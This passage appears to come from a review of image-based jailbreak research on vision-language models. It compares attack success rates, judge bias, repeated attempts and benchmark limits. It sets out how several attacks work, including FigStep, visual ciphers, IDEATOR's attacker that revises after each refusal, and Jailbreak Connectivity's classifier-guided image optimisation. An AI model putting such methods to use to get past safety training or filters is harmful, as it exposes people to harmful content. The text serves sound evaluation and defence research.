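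The definition of harm matters most in milder areas such as legal opinions, where it is less clear which answers are harmful. Using GPT-6 as the judge, Zhang and colleagues classed 9 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to typed requests for legal opinions as harmful. The original MM-SafetyBench study used a different judge and counted at least 79 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's answers in that area as harmful. The models differ too, but such a large gap is probably due in part to the definition of harm.

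Both groups ran each attack five times. Zhang and colleagues averaged the five success rates. In their main results, Azulay and colleagues instead count a request as a success if any of the five attempts worked. Counting this way raises FigStep's rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 4 to 10 per cent.

Comparing success rates within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. In a study of which properties of a picture matter, Chen and colleagues ran FigStep on five models with the same 313 requests, one attempt per request and the same judge. It succeeded on none of the requests with GPT-4o, 1 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 per cent with Qwen3-VL-8B, 29 per cent with Gemma-3-4B and 73 per cent with GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Differences this large are very unlikely to come from the judge or from chance.

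### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher succeeded on 15.1 per cent of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the first attempt. The formula predicts 1 − 0.849⁵, or about 56 per cent, for five attempts. The measured rate was 40.9 per cent. Most of their other results also fall short of the prediction:

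| Attack and model | One attempt | Five attempts | Predicted for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.1% | 40.9% | 55.9% |
| Visual cipher, GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 8.2% | 17.6% |
| Visual cipher, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 34.8% |
| Text replacement, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| FigStep, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 45.9% | 86.5% |
| FigStep, Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 10.1% | 41.3% |

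The formula fails because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose the cipher never works on 52 per cent of requests and works on 31.5 per cent of attempts at the other 48 per cent. One attempt then succeeds on 0.48 × 0.315, or 15.1 per cent of all requests, and five attempts succeed on 40.8 per cent. These numbers are invented to fit the reported rates, and other mixtures would fit as well. If this one were right, a thousand attempts would succeed on only 48 per cent of requests, whereas the formula would predict nearly 100 per cent.

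The visual cipher result on Claude would be weak evidence by itself. It rests on 24 successes in 159 first attempts, and if the true rate were 10 per cent for every request, the formula would predict the measured 41 per cent. Chance is less likely to explain the FigStep results. On Gemini 3 Flash, four more attempts didn't raise the success rate, so the model apparently responded to each request in much the same way every time. The cipher used a new code for each attempt, which gave the model's responses more chance to vary.

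A label such as "one attempt" can also be misleading. Azulay and colleagues list the same success rates for their riddles under one attempt and under five, because both figures already include several combinations of riddles.

### When the judge changes

Chen and colleagues scored answers with two automatic judges, GPT-4o mini following the StrongREJECT instructions and a smaller model fine-tuned for the same task. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by about 2, 8, 10 and 18 percentage points on Gemma-3-4B's answers to four versions of FigStep. The researchers therefore treat 10 points as a rough margin. When two attacks differ by about that much, they rely on the direction of the difference rather than its exact size.

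These are the rates for three of the versions:

| Picture | GPT-4o mini | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 29% | 28% |
| FigStep, smaller and with padding | 46% | 38% |
| FigStep, surrounded by related scenes | 60% | 50% |

Padding raised the success rate by 17 points when GPT-4o mini judged the answers and by 11 when the fine-tuned judge did. Not all of this difference comes from the judges, because the fine-tuned judge scored three answers per request and GPT-4o mini scored only one. The 18-point gap is even less certain, because for that version the fine-tuned judge originally scored answers to a substitute picture filled with noise.

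A 10-point difference between judges is enough to reverse many reported improvements. Suppose one judge scores an old attack at 50 per cent and a new one at 58. If a second judge also scores the old attack at 50 per cent but the new one at 48, the new attack looks worse.

Zhang and colleagues report a lead of this kind over FORCE, another attack designed for transfer. Using images built on Qwen3-VL-8B, their attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 79 per cent on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 66 and 75 per cent for FORCE. The averages varied by only about one point over the five runs, but repeating a test with the same judge can't reveal that judge's bias. Their lead of more than 24 points over FigStep on commercial models is much harder to explain by judge bias.

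Using a judge from the same company as the target raises a further concern. GPT-4o mini classified none of GPT-4o's answers to the four FigStep versions as successes, while the fine-tuned judge, which isn't an OpenAI model, put the success rates between 5 and 10 per cent. GPT-4o nearly always refused by either judge's results, but the difference between no successes and one in ten would matter to an attacker who can keep trying.

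Chen and colleagues also had a person label 250 answers, and the person agreed with GPT-4o mini on 80 per cent of them. They deliberately chose many borderline answers, so agreement on typical answers is probably higher. Using the human labels would have changed the success rates by at most about seven points and would not have changed the main conclusions. Because only one person labelled the answers, the check can't measure how much people would disagree with each other.

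Chance also affects reported success rates. When Gemma-3-4B answered the same input twice, the two answers received opposite verdicts 10 to 12 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 313 requests, their comparisons of related collages could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 10 percentage points.

### The model or the whole service

A success rate for a commercial model may also depend on filters that the researchers can't see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers to Chen and colleagues' 313 requests when the collage contained panels of noise, but every request in the logs had received an empty reply or an error. Anthropic's service had stopped them all, for reasons not recorded in the logs, so the result can't be used to judge how the model would have answered.

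The same problem affected comparisons between other pictures. The service stopped 4 per cent of requests with unrelated photographs and 42 per cent of those with generated scenes that matched the request. Requests with photographs succeeded more often overall (32 per cent against 22), but among requests that got past the service's checks, those with matching scenes succeeded more often (about 38 per cent against 33). We can't tell from either comparison which kind of picture affects the model more, because the requests that got through may have been unusual.

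The noise collages' success rate of zero counts blocked requests as failures. That is the right way to measure whether an attack on the service works, but not whether safety training works on images. A useful test would report the success rate both with and without the blocked requests.

### An attacker that revises its attempts

Many attacks use a fixed prompt and picture for each request. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) instead uses one VLM to attack another. The attacking model writes a text and a description of a picture, and an image generator produces the picture. If the target refuses, the attacking model analyzes the response to identify what went wrong, then generates a new attempt. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the target. The program can also start several separate attacks from scratch.

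Wang and colleagues tested this on MiniGPT-4, a model from 2023, with 100 requests from AdvBench. People checked whether the answers were relevant and usable. These are the success rates for different numbers of separate lines and revisions:

| Separate lines | No revision | One revision each | Two revisions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 68% |
| 3 | 64% | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 78% | 87% | 90% |
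| 7 | 85% | 92% | 94% |

The attacker reached the final success rate of 94 per cent with up to 21 attempts per request, though it averaged 5.34. Most of the gain seems to come from trying again rather than from learning from earlier attempts. With three attempts, the attacker succeeded on 68 per cent of requests when it revised its work and 64 per cent when it started afresh each time. Seven fresh starts succeeded on 85 per cent of requests, compared with 80 per cent for nine attempts split among three lines of revision.

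The number of attempts also affects the comparison with other methods. The same requests succeeded 35 per cent of the time without an attack, 66 per cent with MM-SafetyBench's pictures and 68 per cent with Qi and colleagues' optimised image. IDEATOR has a higher success rate than both attacks when allowed 21 attempts, but succeeds only 45 per cent of the time with a single attempt. The other methods use fixed inputs and appear to have had only one attempt each.

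Attacks succeeded on 86 per cent of requests with text alone, 85 per cent with pictures alone and 94 per cent with both, so adding pictures to the text helped only a little. Text-only attacks were more likely to fail on requests about crime, and picture-only attacks on those about hate speech and self-harm.

The attacks also transferred well between these older models, as readable pop-ups did between agents. Prompts and images made to attack MiniGPT-4 succeeded 82 per cent of the time on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat (up from 7 per cent without an attack), 88 per cent on InstructBLIP (up from 12) and 75 per cent on Chameleon (up from 16).

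### An attacker that models its target

Jailbreak Connectivity adapts to a target model without holding a conversation. It collects examples of how the target responds to attack images and trains two small classifiers on them. One predicts from an image whether the target will answer at all, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. These predictions guide the optimisation of new images on an open model, so the attacker needs the target's replies but not its weights.

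The method also searches for many working images at once. Zhang and colleagues propose that successful images form connected regions, so an attacker can gradually change one into another without passing through images that fail. In an example on Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images they sampled along an optimised curve between two successful images worked, but only 12 did along a straight blend of the same two. A defence that recognises one known image would therefore be of little use against the rest.

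They ran their tests between 16 September and 20 October 2026. With full access to the weights, the attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86 per cent on InternVL3.5-8B and 98 per cent on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for the typed requests alone. On commercial models, it succeeded much more often than FigStep:

| Target | FigStep | Jailbreak Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
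| GPT-5.6 | 17.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.7% | 47.1% |

The classifiers account for part of the transfer, since leaving one out lowered the success rate on the two open transfer targets by 15 to 31 points. But they aren't essential for transfer in general, because FORCE came within about four points without them. Together with UltraBreak, these results suggest that optimised images transfer better between recent models than Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024, at least when the attack is designed for transfer.

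The results for the two commercial models need some caution. Zhang and colleagues give no rates for typed requests on these models in their main results, so it's unclear how much the images added. They identify one model only as GPT-5.6, a name OpenAI uses for several models, including Sol and Terra. On GPT-5.6, the 13 topics have exactly the same order of difficulty for FigStep and the new attack, from political lobbying as the hardest to privacy as the easiest. The model's strictness on each topic could explain some agreement, but a perfect match is surprising for two such different attacks, and on the open models the order varied a lot between attacks. A replication by another group would be valuable.

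### Why a fixed benchmark understates these attackers

Wang and colleagues turned IDEATOR's output into a fixed benchmark, VLJailbreakBench. For its harder part, they used a version of IDEATOR with stronger Gemini models to attack GPT-4o mini and kept attempts that succeeded. They ran these saved attempts on 11 models as of February 2025. The attempts succeeded 72 per cent of the time on GPT-4o mini, 46 per cent on GPT-4o and 20 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

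Even GPT-4o mini resisted more than a quarter of the attempts that had previously worked on it. Random variation in its answers or a different verdict from the judge could explain this. The other models were tested with saved attempts designed for GPT-4o mini, which weren't revised after a refusal. An attacker targeting Claude would have revised them against Claude, and would probably have succeeded on more than 20 per cent of the requests.

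Developers can also train a model on published attacks or similar ones. Its benchmark score then improves even if a new attack would still work.

A fixed set of prompts can also exaggerate progress if they were selected for their success against older models but not the newer one. OpenAI assembled such a set from prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were expected to score lower for this reason. To test whether the newer model's robustness generalises, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

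The same document describes a harder test, in which attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports the results by number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This is the counterpart of Azulay and colleagues' rule. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of progress than a high score on old prompts.

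### What developers and outside testers report

These jailbreak tests cover the model without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products. The company says those classifiers make harmful help much harder to get. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak requests about cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither account describes these tests as using images.

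OpenAI tests image inputs separately, using forbidden requests that combine text and pictures. Astra generally gave safe answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI says its tests of difficult requests ran without system-level safeguards, but doesn't say whether the image tests did too. It also doesn't describe the pictures as optimised or the requests as disguised. The results are therefore stronger evidence about openly harmful requests with pictures than about image-based jailbreaks.

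Switching reasoning on can also change how readily a model refuses, as the blank-image experiments showed. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in its products, because most people use the models that way. It also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, since its tests, judges and policies change. OpenAI's list of publications, *Deployment safety*, already includes later documents on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

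Other developers measured different things. The Gemma 4 team tested the models on images with all filters off and reported few policy violations, but did not report how the models fared against an adaptive attacker. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without safeguards, but measured prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

Independent tests lag behind the newest releases. The most recent commercial models tested in the image jailbreak studies are GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and the open-weight Kimi K3 do not appear in the studies by Zhang and colleagues or Azulay and colleagues, or in Wu and colleagues' study of harmful scenes. Success rates on older models are a poor guide to the newer ones, since the visual cipher's success rate differed greatly even between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
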